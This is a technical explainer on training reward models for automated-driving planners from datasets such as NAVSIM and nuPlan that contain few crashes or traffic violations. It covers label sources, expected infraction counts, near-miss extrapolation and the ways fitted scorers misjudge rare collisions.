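# Learning reward models for driving from data with few serious traffic infractions

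## What a driving score is and where its labels come from

A driving score is a number that expresses how good a planned or driven path is. Developers of automated vehicles use driving scores to pick a path, train the software that proposes paths, and compare systems. Some compute the score with hand-written formulas, which gives a rule-based score. Others train a neural network, called a reward model or scorer, to predict it.

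A car is travelling at 5 metres per second (18 km/h) on a two-lane city street. A delivery van has stopped in its lane 12 metres ahead, and the opposite lane is clear. Over the next four seconds, the car could brake gently and wait two metres behind the van, move out and pass with 80 centimetres to spare, or move out one metre less and clip the van.

A usable score must put the last option far below the other two. The order of waiting and passing is more a matter of judgement and depends on the view ahead, how long the van is likely to stay, and whether the centre line is solid. A mistake there usually causes some delay. The most important distinction is between passing and clipping, but those two paths are also the most alike. They are never more than a metre apart, while the waiting car ends up ten metres behind the passing one.

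A trajectory is a vehicle's path over a few seconds, including its timing. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced a widely used planning benchmark, defines it as a sequence of future poses (positions and headings) over four seconds. *DriveDPO* (2025) describes the system's output as eight points half a second apart. The planner is the system that proposes or chooses the trajectory to drive, and the candidate pool is the set of trajectories it chooses from. Most driving scores combine sub-scores, such as those for collision, drivable area, progress and comfort. A sub-score that multiplies the rest is called a gate, because a zero there makes the whole score zero. NAVSIM's rule-based score, the PDM score, has gates for collisions and for leaving the road.

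Other terms come from reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a number after each one and adjusts itself to collect more. Its policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does next, so a learned planner is a policy. The number is the reward. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the program's goal as the discounted total of the rewards over time, which is called the return:

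G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The terms r₀, r₁, … are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The difference between reward and return matters when the car is behind the van. The review cites an example from Knox and colleagues in which a static obstacle blocks the road and each moment of waiting brings a small penalty. Over a long enough wait, these penalties can add up to more than the single penalty for a crash, and the program may then learn to drive into the obstacle.

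### What people use a score for

The most direct use of a driving score is to choose among candidate trajectories. *DriveFuture* (2026) formalizes this as selecting the candidate with the highest score S(o, τ), given an observation o and candidates τ₁ to τ_N. *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) compares planners that score between 4,096 and 16,384 candidates in every scene. An entry that chose this way won the 2024 NAVSIM contest, which had 143 teams. It extended TransFuser, an established planner that outputs a single trajectory, by predicting sub-scores for many sampled trajectories. On the benchmark's later leaderboard, it scored 91.3 out of 100, compared with 83.9 for TransFuser.

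The planner drives the trajectory with the highest score, so only the order of scores within a scene affects its choice. Adding ten points to all three options behind the van changes nothing. But if a single trajectory that would cause a collision gets the highest score among thousands of safe ones, the planner will drive it and crash.

In reinforcement learning, the distances between scores matter as well as their order. Suppose passing the van earns 0.9, waiting 0.6 and clipping it 0.5. The order is acceptable, but a planner that tries to pass and clips the van on one attempt in five would still average 0.82, so training would push it towards passing. *DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a learned reward model with about a billion parameters for reinforcement learning, and fine-tuning with it raised one planner's PDM score from 89.1 to 90.7.

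The last use is evaluation, in which researchers average the score over many scenes to compare planners. They often use the same formula for training and evaluation, so the evaluation misses any gap in the training signal. *NAVSIM* acknowledges that the first version of the PDM score ignored traffic lights and stop signs. A planner trained and tested on that score alone therefore received no penalty for running a red light. The benchmark's second version uses an extended PDM score that includes traffic-light compliance.

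### Where the labels come from

To learn a score, a model needs trajectories that someone or something has already labelled with the right answer. Regression predicts a quantity on a continuous scale, such as how far the car gets, while classification predicts which of a few categories a case belongs to, such as collision or no collision. Wu and colleagues use both in one model. For progress, they penalise the squared difference between the prediction ŝ and the label s, (ŝ − s)². For the yes-or-no sub-scores, they use cross-entropy, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where y is 1 or 0 and p is the predicted probability of a 1. Cross-entropy grows without limit as the model approaches certainty in the wrong answer.

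**Human demonstrations** are the cheapest labels to collect. Each recording contains only the trajectory the driver took, and other trajectories are usually scored by their distance from it. In the van example, this can rank a collision above a safe stop. Suppose the recorded driver passed the van with clearance. The path that clips the van is at most one metre from the recorded path at each of the eight points. A car that waits behind the van, braking at 1.25 m/s², lags the passing car by 0.625t² metres after t seconds, an average of 4 metres over those points. Clipping the van therefore scores better than waiting. *NAVSIM* makes the same criticism in general terms, that distance measures penalise safe trajectories for being different. Inverse reinforcement learning gets more from demonstrations by inferring a reward function that makes sense of the driver's choices, but it too starts from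 recordings of what drivers did.

**Human ratings and comparisons** score counterfactual trajectories, meaning ones that nobody drove. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) had expert labellers at Waymo rate three five-second trajectories at critical moments on a scale from 0 to 10. They argue that formulas fail in the unusual situations that matter, because nobody has annotated the position of each bird in a flock, and a car may be right to put two wheels off the road in an emergency. Ratings are slow to collect, and Waymo's public release covers a validation set of 479 driving segments.

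Comparisons are easier for the rater, who only picks the better of two trajectories. *DriveJudge* (2026) tests scoring methods on 862 such pairs and counts how often the method gives the preferred trajectory the higher score. Fitting a score to such pairs is called preference learning. A comparison records which trajectory is better but not by how much, so "passing is better than clipping" and "passing is better than waiting" look the same in the data. GPT-4 annotated the 862 pairs, and people verified the annotations. Chen and colleagues go further and let a vision-language model, which takes images and text together, judge legality. It gives 0 for running a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line, and 1 otherwise. If the centre line were solid, passing the van would get 0.5.

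**Formulas applied to annotated scenes** need a map and the positions of all road users. NAVSIM's procedure takes a proposed trajectory, simulates at ten steps per second how a car would follow it, and moves all other road users along their recorded paths. It then checks, among other things, whether the car overlaps another road user or leaves the drivable area. A trajectory that clips a van gets a zero after a fraction of a second of computing, and no real collision is needed. The main attraction is scale, since scoring 4,096 candidates for each of NAVSIM's roughly 103,000 training samples would give more than 400 million labelled trajectories.

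*S2Planner* (2026) points out that the result measures one plan against a fixed future and leaves out how others would react to it. For example, an oncoming driver who would have braked for the passing car keeps coming. The labels also depend on the accuracy of the annotations. In nuPlan, the data set underneath NAVSIM, software infers that a traffic light is green when vehicles move through the junction and red when they slow or stand before it, so a driver who runs a red light can cause it to be labelled green. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, checked about 1,000 frames by hand and found that the method was 68.7 per cent accurate, slightly better than the camera-based detector they compared it with.

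**Simulator outcomes** come from letting the planner drive in simulation. In a closed-loop test, the planner's actions change what happens next, whereas an open-loop test compares its plan with a fixed recording. Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark that *DriveDPO* uses, counts a run as a success if the car reaches its destination in time without a traffic violation. It also computes a driving score from the share of the route completed and the penalties for violations. Simulated crashes do no real damage, so researchers can generate as many as they need. But simulated images differ from real ones, and someone has to program how other road users behave. In nuPlan's reactive simulation, other vehicles follow a simple car-following rule, while pedestrians and cyclists replay the recording and will collide with a car that has stopped in their path. A failed run also doesn't show which of the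 planner's many decisions caused the failure.

### What the public data sets contain

Three data sets recur in this field. Karnchanachari and colleagues describe nuPlan, and NAVSIM is a filtered portion of it. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) built the third, nuScenes, for detecting and tracking objects, and it has no driving score of its own.

| Data set | Recorded driving | Vehicles and drivers | Selection of scenes |
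|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | 1,282 hours in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore; sensor data for 128 hours | 31 identically equipped vehicles, all under manual control | Predefined routes; no heavy rain, no night; software sorts moments into 73 scenario types |
| NAVSIM | About 103,000 training and 12,000 test samples, from 120 hours of nuPlan | The nuPlan drivers | Automatic filter that removes trivial scenes and scenes where the human scores badly |
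| nuScenes | 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds (5.5 hours) in Boston and Singapore | Two Renault Zoe electric cars | Picked by hand from 15 hours for being "interesting" |

nuPlan's drivers had instructions to drive naturally and safely. Karnchanachari and colleagues insisted on manual driving because recordings of automated vehicles might teach a planner bad habits. That is sensible for imitation, and it means that the collection excludes poor driving by design. It does include awkward situations, among them double parking in Boston, so stopped vans are not hard to find. Drivers who hit them are another matter.

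NAVSIM also drops a scene if simply holding speed and direction scores above 0.8, since a model would learn little from it, or if the human trajectory scores below 0.8. The second rule is meant to remove annotation errors and ensure that an acceptable solution exists. But a driver who really caused a collision with another vehicle would score zero, so the rule would discard that scene too. After filtering, the human drivers score 100 out of 100 on the test set for avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area and keeping a safe time to collision. Their overall score is 94.8, and they lose nearly all of the missing points on progress.

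*DriveCritic* (2025) finds much the same with the extended PDM score. The human drivers' safety sub-scores are close to the maximum, and the noticeable losses are in progress, lane keeping and comfort. These low sub-scores often record a sensible detour. For example, the lane-keeping rule fails a car that stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds, as it must to pass a stopped van. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) explains that the benchmark now waives a sub-score where the human driver failed it too.

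nuScenes looks more promising at first, because its makers chose potentially dangerous situations on purpose, including jaywalkers and incorrect behaviour. These are mostly hazards that the recording car met, and 5.5 hours is very little driving. Waymo searched on a far larger scale. Xu and colleagues ran an automatic search over 6.4 million miles of driving logs, then had people review the results, and kept about 0.03 per cent as rare and challenging. Yet a rare scene is still different from a serious infraction, meaning a violation that injures or could readily injure someone, such as a collision, running a red light or leaving the road. A driver who brakes in time for a falling scooter has produced a rare scene and an excellent trajectory.

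Chen and colleagues conclude that the established data sets are sufficient for training planners by imitation but poorly suited to reward models. Careful drivers produced the data, so very few examples deserve a low score. A reward model has to distinguish passing a van from hitting one, even though its training data contains many examples of the first and almost none of the second.

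## Counting the serious infractions in a data set

Before fitting a reward model, a developer can estimate how many serious infractions of each kind the data are likely to contain. This expected count, λ, is the event's rate per mile multiplied by the number of miles recorded. If events happen independently and at a steady rate, the actual count follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of finding none is e^(−λ). That chance is about 5 per cent when λ is 3 and about 90 per cent when λ is 0.1.

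### Expected counts for nuPlan

The collision rates come from national statistics. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, gives 6.18 million police-reported crashes and 3.294 trillion miles driven in its *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), or 1.9 crashes per million miles. The rate for a single recording car is higher, because a crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average and the recording car could be any of them. The National Safety Council (NSC) lists NHTSA's estimate of 10.9 million vehicles involved, which works out to 3.3 reported crashes per million miles for one car.

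nuPlan's size is stated in hours, so the calculation also needs a speed. At an assumed average of 15 miles per hour, which is plausible for city driving with stops, its 1,282 hours come to 19,230 miles.

| Event, most severe first | US total, 2024 | Rate per million miles | Expected in nuPlan | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal crash | 55,620 vehicles | 0.017 | 0.0003 | 99.97% |
| Pedestrian or cyclist killed or injured | 132,705 people | 0.040 | 0.0008 | 99.9% |
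| Crash with injuries | 3,074,500 vehicles | 0.93 | 0.018 | 98% |
| Crash with property damage only | 7,815,000 vehicles | 2.4 | 0.046 | 96% |
| Any police-reported crash | 10,945,000 vehicles | 3.3 | 0.064 | 94% |

The property-damage row includes both scraped bumpers and wrecks. NHTSA's *Overview of the 2024 Crash Investigation Sampling System* (2025) provides a middle category of 2.88 million crashes, just under half of the total, in which a passenger vehicle was towed away or someone outside a vehicle was hurt or killed.

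Several of these inputs are debatable, but none changes the conclusion. Doubling the assumed speed doubles the expected count to 0.13. Using NSC's own estimate of 23.3 million vehicles, which includes unreported crashes, instead raises the count to 0.14. Other corrections lower it. NHTSA links 30 per cent of the 2024 deaths to alcohol-impaired drivers, who are presumably absent from a professional recording fleet. The death rate has also fallen since then, from 1.19 per 100 million miles in 2024 to 1.10 in 2025 (NHTSA, 2026), and Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) gives the agency's early estimate of 1.02 for January to June 2026. In many of the remaining crashes, another driver would be at fault, so the recording car's trajectory would deserve no penalty.

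A data set would need to be about 16 times the size of nuPlan to contain one reported crash on average, and about 56 times the size to contain one with injuries. At the same rates, the 6.4 million miles that Waymo searched for rare scenes would contain about 21 reported crashes, six of them with injuries, and most likely no deaths.

Crash statistics don't show when someone runs a red light without hitting anything or lets a wheel briefly leave the road, because the police learn of these violations only if something else goes wrong. The developer has to count them in the recordings, for example by checking the video of each approach to a red light.

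### What a count of zero proves

Suppose the check finds no violations. If each of n independent trials has probability p of producing one, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about −ln(0.05)/n, or 3/n. This is the "rule of three", which gives 3/n as an upper bound on the rate, with 95 per cent confidence, after n trials without an event.

For nuPlan, dividing 3 by 19,230 miles gives an upper bound of 156 crashes per million miles, or 47 times the national rate. So even if the data set contains no crashes, its drivers could crash up to 47 times as often per mile as the average American driver. Lowering the bound to the national rate would require about 900,000 crash-free miles.

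The rule requires independent trials, and consecutive video frames are not independent. A car standing at a stop line will almost certainly still be there a tenth of a second later. Twenty seconds of waiting at a red light, recorded at ten frames per second, gives 200 frames without a violation, and counting each frame as a trial would put the rate below 1.5 per cent. But the driver made only one decision, whether to wait or go, and with one trial the upper bound on the rate is 95 per cent.

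A better unit is the approach to a red light or, for collisions, either the mile driven or the encounter with another road user. Even these observations are clustered, because the same people drive the same routes. nuPlan used 31 cars. If each car had one regular driver and none of those drivers habitually drove through late amber lights, as many as 9 per cent of similar drivers could still have that habit.

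### Why the examples are missing

A very low count can mean that the event never occurs in the data, occurs too rarely, or occurs without a label. It matters which explanation applies because each has a different remedy.

NAVSIM's training set contains no at-fault collisions with other vehicles, because its filter would remove them. Recording ten times as much data and filtering it the same way would still produce none, so someone has to construct the bad trajectories or write the rule by hand.

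Waymo's logs are closer to data in which the event occurs too rarely. Twenty-one crashes are enough to study individually, but they would be spread over rear-end collisions, turning conflicts, and crashes with cyclists and parked cars, with perhaps a handful of each. Recording more driving helps here, as does searching the logs for the right moments and weighting them more heavily in training. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the amount of data needed grows dramatically as events become rarer, and that having few informative examples also makes the training signal noisier.

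A data set can contain violations that are not labeled. The traffic light labels in nuPlan are inferred, and a driver who runs a red light can cause that light to be labeled green. Searching all 1,282 hours for cars crossing on red could therefore miss these violations. The remedy is to correct the annotations, which may be far cheaper than staging or simulating new violations.

The expected number of crashes in a data set helps explain why its labels show none. If about 20 are expected, the labels or the filter are suspect, but if only 0.06 are expected, the absence needs no further explanation. No national rate is available for red-light violations, so the only safe check is to inspect a random sample of junction crossings by hand.

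Unlike the human driving discussed so far, planners' candidate pools contain many trajectories that no sensible driver would try, such as swerving across the kerb or driving at full speed into a queue of traffic. If only one candidate in a hundred broke a rule, a pool of 4,096 would contain about 41 violations per scene, or more than four million across NAVSIM's training scenes. The true share varies with the planner.

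Four million violations from the same 120 hours of driving offer limited variety, because they share the same streets and surrounding traffic. They are also spread unevenly across types, since a candidate can run a red light only in a scene that has one. The developer should therefore count the violations in the pool by type and record how many different scenes they come from. The count also goes out of date. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), which trains a planner against simulated traffic designed to make it fail, points out that a planner's failures become rarer and move to other situations as it improves.

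### What near misses add

Recordings of human driving contain near-crashes as well as crashes. Guo, Klauer and colleagues, in a report for the US Department of Transportation, evaluated near-crashes as a substitute for crashes because studies of everyday driving usually record so few crashes. Liu and Feng argue that training needs both, since a model should be trained on examples of drivers avoiding a crash as well as failing to avoid one.

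The usual measure is time to collision, the time left before two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and direction. For a car driving straight at a stationary obstacle, it is the gap divided by the speed. The car in the earlier example, 12 metres behind a stopped van at 5 metres per second, starts with a time to collision of 2.4 seconds. If it brakes gently and stops two metres short, the lowest value is about 1.8 seconds, which is still above 1.5 seconds, a common threshold for a safety-critical encounter.

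*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) uses a two-dimensional version of time to collision for junctions. It treats each vehicle as a rectangle and divides the distance between the rectangles, measured along the direction of relative motion, by the relative speed. If the rectangles would miss each other, the time to collision is infinite. This is a weakness for the van example, because a car driving straight past the van has an infinite value whether the gap is 80 centimetres or five. Side clearance therefore needs its own measure. For crossing traffic, *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) cites Songchitruksa and Tarko's study of right-angle crashes, which used post-encroachment time, the interval between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it.

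#### From near misses to a crash rate

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the far ends of distributions. Hydrologists use it to estimate floods higher than any on record, and road safety researchers use it to estimate crashes from near misses. The method takes the lowest time to collision from each encounter, which also avoids counting successive frames separately, and keeps the encounters below a threshold c. Let y be how far an encounter falls below c. For a suitable threshold, the chance that y exceeds a given value is approximately

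P(Y > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets how spread out the values are and ξ sets how quickly the tail thins. Both are fitted to the near misses. A crash means that the time to collision reaches zero, so y = c, and the probability that a near miss becomes a crash is

R = (1 + ξc/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Multiplying R by the number of near misses per mile gives a crash rate per mile, without a single crash in the data.

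At one junction in Leeds, Liu and colleagues fitted c = 0.8 seconds, σ = 0.21 and ξ = −0.15. These values give R = 0.0035, so about one in 280 encounters that close would end in a crash. If nuPlan contained 20 such encounters and the same values applied, its expected crash count would be 0.07, close to the 0.064 from national statistics.

The extrapolation can also fail completely. When ξ is negative, the fitted tail ends σ/|ξ| below the threshold. At another of the junctions the fit was c = 1.5, σ = 0.42 and ξ = −0.33, so the tail ends 1.27 seconds below the threshold, at a time to collision of 0.23 seconds. A crash is impossible under that fit, but police recorded two there in three years.

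#### Checks against real crashes

Liu and colleagues simulated rush-hour traffic at five junctions with a learned model of driver behaviour. They extrapolated crash rates from the simulated near misses and compared them with police records for 2021 to 2023. When they fitted each of five simulation runs separately and averaged the predictions, the predicted rates for all five junctions fell within the 95 per cent intervals around the recorded rates. Pooling the runs before fitting reduced this to three junctions.

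This is weaker support than it sounds, because the records contain only 17 crashes and the intervals are therefore wide. For example, three crashes in three years give a range from 0.21 to 2.92 a year. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also have fallen inside all five intervals. The published formula for the annual rate leaves out the number of near misses below the threshold, which lowers the estimate, and treats the morning rush as typical of every hour of the year, which raises it.

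Their other result is more useful to someone building a reward model. When they counted crashes in the simulator, they got zero at three junctions and 47,304 a year at another, where police had recorded fewer than three a year. They attributed the learned traffic model's failure to its training data, which contained plenty of near misses but hardly any crashes.

In *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017) extrapolated from near-collisions in a 250,000-kilometre field test of real driving. They found the result reasonable compared with an estimate of rear-end collisions from crash statistics. They had to use outside statistics because, at the US rate, a fleet would average only about half a reported crash of any kind over that distance (155,000 miles).

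The choice of measure affects the result. Åsljung (2017), in *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory*, found that a measure tied to the moment when a collision becomes unavoidable works better than one tied to the collision itself. One plausible reason is that the same time to collision is more dangerous at higher speed. With hard braking at 8 m/s², a car that is 0.6 seconds from hitting a stationary obstacle can still stop if it is travelling at 5 m/s, but not at 15 m/s.

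Researchers have since applied the method to the kind of data that driving models learn from. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes work by Anis and colleagues, who estimated crash risk from the sensor recordings of automated vehicles in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Their later version adds near misses with roadside infrastructure, so it can also cover some departures from the road.

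#### Whether near misses and crashes have the same causes

The extrapolation assumes that danger increases smoothly from mild encounters to severe ones and then to crashes. That is reasonable for a driver who follows too closely and sometimes brakes late, since a slightly later reaction turns a near miss into a crash. It is much less reasonable for a driver who is looking at a phone and doesn't brake at all, because such a driver may cause a crash with few near misses beforehand. Conversely, a skilled driver who repeatedly squeezes past a van while fully in control may produce many close encounters that were never likely to become crashes.

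*Identification of Failure-Caused Traffic Conflicts in Tracking Systems* describes a method for separating these cases. The method counts an encounter as a genuine conflict only if the acceleration record shows a response to a failure, then works out what would have happened without the evasive action. This should exclude the deliberate squeeze past the van. The method can't identify crashes in which nobody reacted, and a fleet of attentive drivers will record few near misses of that kind either. National statistics are a safer basis for estimating how many of those crashes to expect.

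## Why a model fitted to such data misjudges serious infractions

A developer trains a reward model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until its average error on the labelled trajectories, called the loss, is small. A model can reach a very low loss and still give a collision a high score if the data contain no collisions, too few, or only unlabelled ones.

### Regions with no examples

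The loss consists of one term for each training example. Two models that agree on every training trajectory therefore have the same loss, even if one scores a collision at 0 and the other at 0.95. Which model training produces depends on the network's structure, its starting parameters and any regularisation (an extra penalty that keeps the parameters small). Developers usually choose these for reasons unrelated to how the model scores collisions.

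In the example of the stopped van, suppose the data contain only cars that passed it with 0.8 to 1.6 metres of clearance. Their scores fall from 0.90 to 0.86 as the clearance c grows, because a wider swing is less comfortable. The straight line 0.90 − 0.05(c − 0.8) fits these examples perfectly. The path that clips the van has a clearance of −0.2 metres, so its predicted score is 0.95, higher than that of any recorded trajectory. Strong regularisation would flatten the line and lower the collision's score only to about 0.88. Many neural networks consist of piecewise linear units, so they also extrapolate in straight lines far from their data.

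A developer could instead pick a model whose output returns to 0 for inputs far from its training data. Such a model would score the collision correctly, but it would also give 0 to an unfamiliar manoeuvre that is right, such as putting two wheels off the road in an emergency.

If the collision sub-score is yes-or-no and no training trajectory collides, cross-entropy reduces to −log(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of a collision, so every example pushes p down. The quickest way to lower p is to adjust a constant term that applies to all inputs, which leaves the model predicting almost no risk anywhere, including on a path through the van.

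### One collision among 10,000 trajectories

A few collisions in the data have little effect on a loss averaged over all trajectories. Suppose that 9,999 of 10,000 trajectories have a true score of 0.9 and one, a collision, has a score of 0. A model that outputs 0.9 for everything has a squared error of 0.81 on the collision and none elsewhere, an average of 0.000081. A model that scores the collision correctly but is off by 0.01 on all the others has a higher average loss, about 0.0001.

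More generally, let ρ be the share of collisions and Δ the gap between an ordinary score and a collision's score. Giving collisions an ordinary score adds ρΔ² to the loss. A model that scores them correctly has a lower loss only if its root-mean-square error on everything else stays below Δ√(ρ/(1 − ρ)), which is 0.009 in this example.

A flexible enough network could get all 10,000 right and bring the loss to zero. The trade-off appears when the network is too small, training stops too early, or the input lacks the necessary detail. Suppose the van's door is slightly open, the cameras don't resolve it, and one of 1,000 trajectories that look identical to the model hits the door. The output with the lowest squared error is their average reward, 0.8991. That average is accurate, but a planner using it would treat all 1,000 trajectories as excellent.

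Cross-entropy is somewhat better in this respect because it penalises confident mistakes heavily. Always predicting the true rate of 1 in 10,000 gives a loss of 0.00102. A model that correctly predicts the collision has a lower loss only if it assigns the other trajectories an average collision probability below about 0.1 per cent, which is still demanding.

*Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the same effect during training. It splits the gradient (the direction and rate at which the loss changes with each parameter) into a part from failures and a part from uneventful samples. For a model with a constant output f and squared error, each failure pushes f towards 1 with a strength of 1 − f, and each uneventful sample pushes it towards 0 with a strength of f. With 10,000 uneventful samples per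 failure, the two parts balance at about f = 0.0001. The paper's own data have even more uneventful samples per failure, but its test problems were a simulated lunar lander and a two-legged walker, so the results don't show how large the effect is in driving.

The risk that a fitted model ignores collisions is probably small when the training data come from a planner's candidate pool. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 8.4 per cent of the trajectories proposed by the planner MeanFuser fail NAVSIM's collision rule, as do 16.6 per cent of those proposed by the planner DiffusionDrive. At 8.4 per cent, a model that ignores collisions has a lower loss than one that accounts for them only if the second model is off by more than 0.27 on the remaining trajectories, and few models are that inaccurate.

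Other violations are rare even there. DiffusionDrive's final trajectories comply with traffic lights in 99.8 per cent of test scenes. In a pool where 0.2 per cent of trajectories run a red light, a model that recognises these violations would have to keep its other errors below 0.04.

### Noise in the gradient

Training uses small random samples of the data, called batches. For each batch, the computer averages the gradient and changes the parameters by a small step. If each batch holds 100 of the 10,000 trajectories, only about one batch in 100 contains the collision. The parameter changes from the other 99 batches are based only on the other trajectories.

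Liu and Feng turned this into a theorem, which they call the curse of rarity. Let Y be the gradient for one parameter from one randomly drawn example. Each example is either a normal event (A) or a critical event (B), and ρ is the share of critical events. The usual estimate of the average gradient μ is the mean of Y over n examples. Liu and Feng's alternative sets the gradient of every normal example to zero before taking the mean, still dividing by n.

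The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- Zero average: the gradients of normal examples cancel out, so E[Y·1_A] = 0, where 1_A is 1 for a normal example and 0 otherwise.
- Equal size: squared gradients are as large for critical examples as for all examples, so E[Y²·1_B] = ρE[Y²].

If the normal gradients cancel, both estimates have the same mean μ. With gradients of equal size, the variance per example of the critical-only estimate is

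V_B = ρE[Y²] − μ² ≤ ρ(E[Y²] − μ²) = ρV_all

and therefore V_all ≥ V_B/ρ. If one example in a million is critical, using all the data makes the variance at least a million times larger.

For example, suppose ρ is 1 in 10,000, and Y is 1 for every critical example and +1 or −1 with equal probability for every normal one. The average gradient is then 0.0001. Reducing the random error to that size takes about 100 million examples with the usual estimate and about 10,000 with the critical-only estimate. Those 10,000 would contain one critical example on average. Removing the noise of the normal examples doesn't supply any critical ones, so the theorem doesn't help a developer whose data set has none.

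Liu and Feng published a revised version in *Nature Communications* in 2024. It states the theorem separately for each parameter and writes the factor as 10^r, where the "rarity" r is −log₁₀ρ. They conclude that the variance grows exponentially with rarity. This is no stronger than the 2022 result, because r is a logarithm and 10^r equals 1/ρ.

The conclusion also requires V_B to stay roughly constant as critical events become rarer. In the small example, V_B and the average gradient both shrink in proportion to ρ, while V_all stays at 1. The signal therefore weakens while the noise stays the same, which is just as bad for training but differs from the stated conclusion.

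#### Whether the assumptions hold for a reward model

Both versions note that the equal-size assumption fits best at the start of training, when the parameters are random. The revised version adds that neither assumption has to hold exactly. But the two assumptions tend to hold at different times when a reward model is trained by regression.

At the start of training, the gradients from normal examples don't cancel. If the model first outputs 0.5 and the true score is 0.9, every normal example pushes the output up. The gradients come closer to cancelling later, when the remaining errors are small and are positive for some examples and negative for others. But by then, a collision that the model still scores at 0.9 has an error 90 times as large as an ordinary error of 0.01, and a squared gradient about 8,100 times as large. If the ordinary errors cancel and one example in 10,000 is a collision,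 using all the data multiplies the variance by about 2.2, whereas the theorem's factor would be 10,000.

The theorem applies better to reinforcement learning where the only reward comes at a crash. Feng, Sun and colleagues tested it on such a task in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained a network to control the eight vehicles nearest to an automated car and make it crash, with a reward of 20 for a crash and 0 otherwise. One version trained on all the data and never improved. Another trained only on critical moments, discarding 99.3 per cent of the time steps, and learned to cause crashes.

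This is good evidence that uneventful data can obscure the signal. In that task, however, the uneventful steps carried almost no information, because only a crash earned a reward. A driving reward model learns about progress and comfort from uneventful examples, so discarding them would remove that information. Feng and colleagues also derived the variance reduction of about 99.3 per cent from the theorem.

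#### A penalty that makes training unstable

*Safe Start* (Lam and Meesena, 2026) reaches a related result by a different route. When a probability p is estimated by counting, the number of samples needed depends on the relative error √((1 − p)/p), which is the standard deviation of a single observation divided by p. This is about 100 when p is 1 in 10,000. By Chebyshev's inequality, a cautious general bound, about 20 million samples are then enough to get within 10 per cent of p with 95 per cent confidence. Established methods of rare-event simulation need far fewer samples because they produce the rare event more often and correct for this afterwards.

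Their main finding is that such methods are not enough when the program has to minimise the risk as well as estimate it. They show this with a search for an extreme quantile of a normal distribution, the value that a random draw exceeds with a chosen, tiny probability. The search started from 0 and moved too slowly with a step size of 0.00001. With 0.0001, the first step overshot to about 5.4. Above the quantile the gradient is at most 1, so each later step moves back by at most 0.0001, and 2,000 steps cover at most 0.2. Larger step sizes sent the search far out of range.

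The search succeeded from a "safe start", a point where the rare event is already no more likely than at the solution. It still needed the rare-event methods, because without them each step took 10,000 times as many samples to be as stable.

Lam and Meesena optimise a decision whose risk a simulator can compute, so their problem is closer to training a planner under a heavy collision penalty than to fitting a reward model to labels. Their result supports starting such training with a planner that already drives carefully.

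### Opposite labels a few centimetres apart

Passing the van with two centimetres to spare might score 0.9, while overlapping it by two centimetres scores 0. Li and colleagues identify this jump as a main difficulty for learned scorers, which receive almost the same input in both cases but have to produce opposite outputs. The score has to change at 22.5 per metre to fall from 0.9 to 0 over four centimetres. It changes slowly elsewhere. If waiting behind the van scores 0.6 and leaves the car ten metres short of where passing would, the average change between the two is 0.03 per metre. Regularisation that keeps a network smooth will tend to make the sudden drop more gradual.

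To place the boundary between safe passes and collisions correctly, the model needs examples close to it on both sides. Suppose the tightest safe pass in the data has 30 centimetres of clearance and the mildest collision overlaps the van by 40 centimetres. Any boundary between the two fits the data. A model that puts it halfway, at an overlap of five centimetres, will accept a path that overlaps the van by three centimetres.

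A model may therefore learn less from the millions of violations in a large candidate pool than their number suggests. Driving across the kerb at full speed is an easy example, and it doesn't help the model learn how close the car can get to a van without hitting it. Li and colleagues make the same objection to scorers that learn from the same fixed list of trajectories for every scene. Whether any of these trajectories falls near the boundary between safe and unsafe driving in a particular scene is a matter of chance, and a longer list adds mostly irrelevant ones. The weakness of planners that generate trajectories for each scene is that their proposals cluster around a few safe options.

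The boundary is also hard to locate from the proposed points alone, because the simulated car that NAVSIM scores can smooth out small deviations in them. Li and colleagues found that a seven-centimetre excursion towards a violation can disappear. A scorer that receives only the proposed points therefore has to learn how the simulated car behaves as well as where the obstacles are.

Better examples can't remove the problem entirely, because the van's position can only be estimated. Suppose the estimate of the clearance has a standard error of ten centimetres. The chance of contact is then 42 per cent at an estimated clearance of two centimetres, 16 per cent at ten and 2 per cent at twenty, so the best possible prediction of the score rises gradually with the estimated clearance. At ten centimetres the expected score is 0.84 × 0.9, or 0.76, which is more than the 0.6 for waiting. Even with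 the best possible predictions, a planner that picks the highest score would accept a 16 per cent chance of hitting the van, because a collision lowers the score by only 0.9.

The scarcity of boundary examples has a modest effect on benchmark results. When Li and colleagues added trajectories on both sides of the boundary to the training data, the share of test scenes in which the chosen trajectory stayed on the drivable area rose from 97.5 to 97.7 per cent for DiffusionDrive and from 98.0 to 98.3 per cent for MeanFuser. Those scorers had already learned from pools with many violations, so a scorer trained on human driving alone would presumably gain more.

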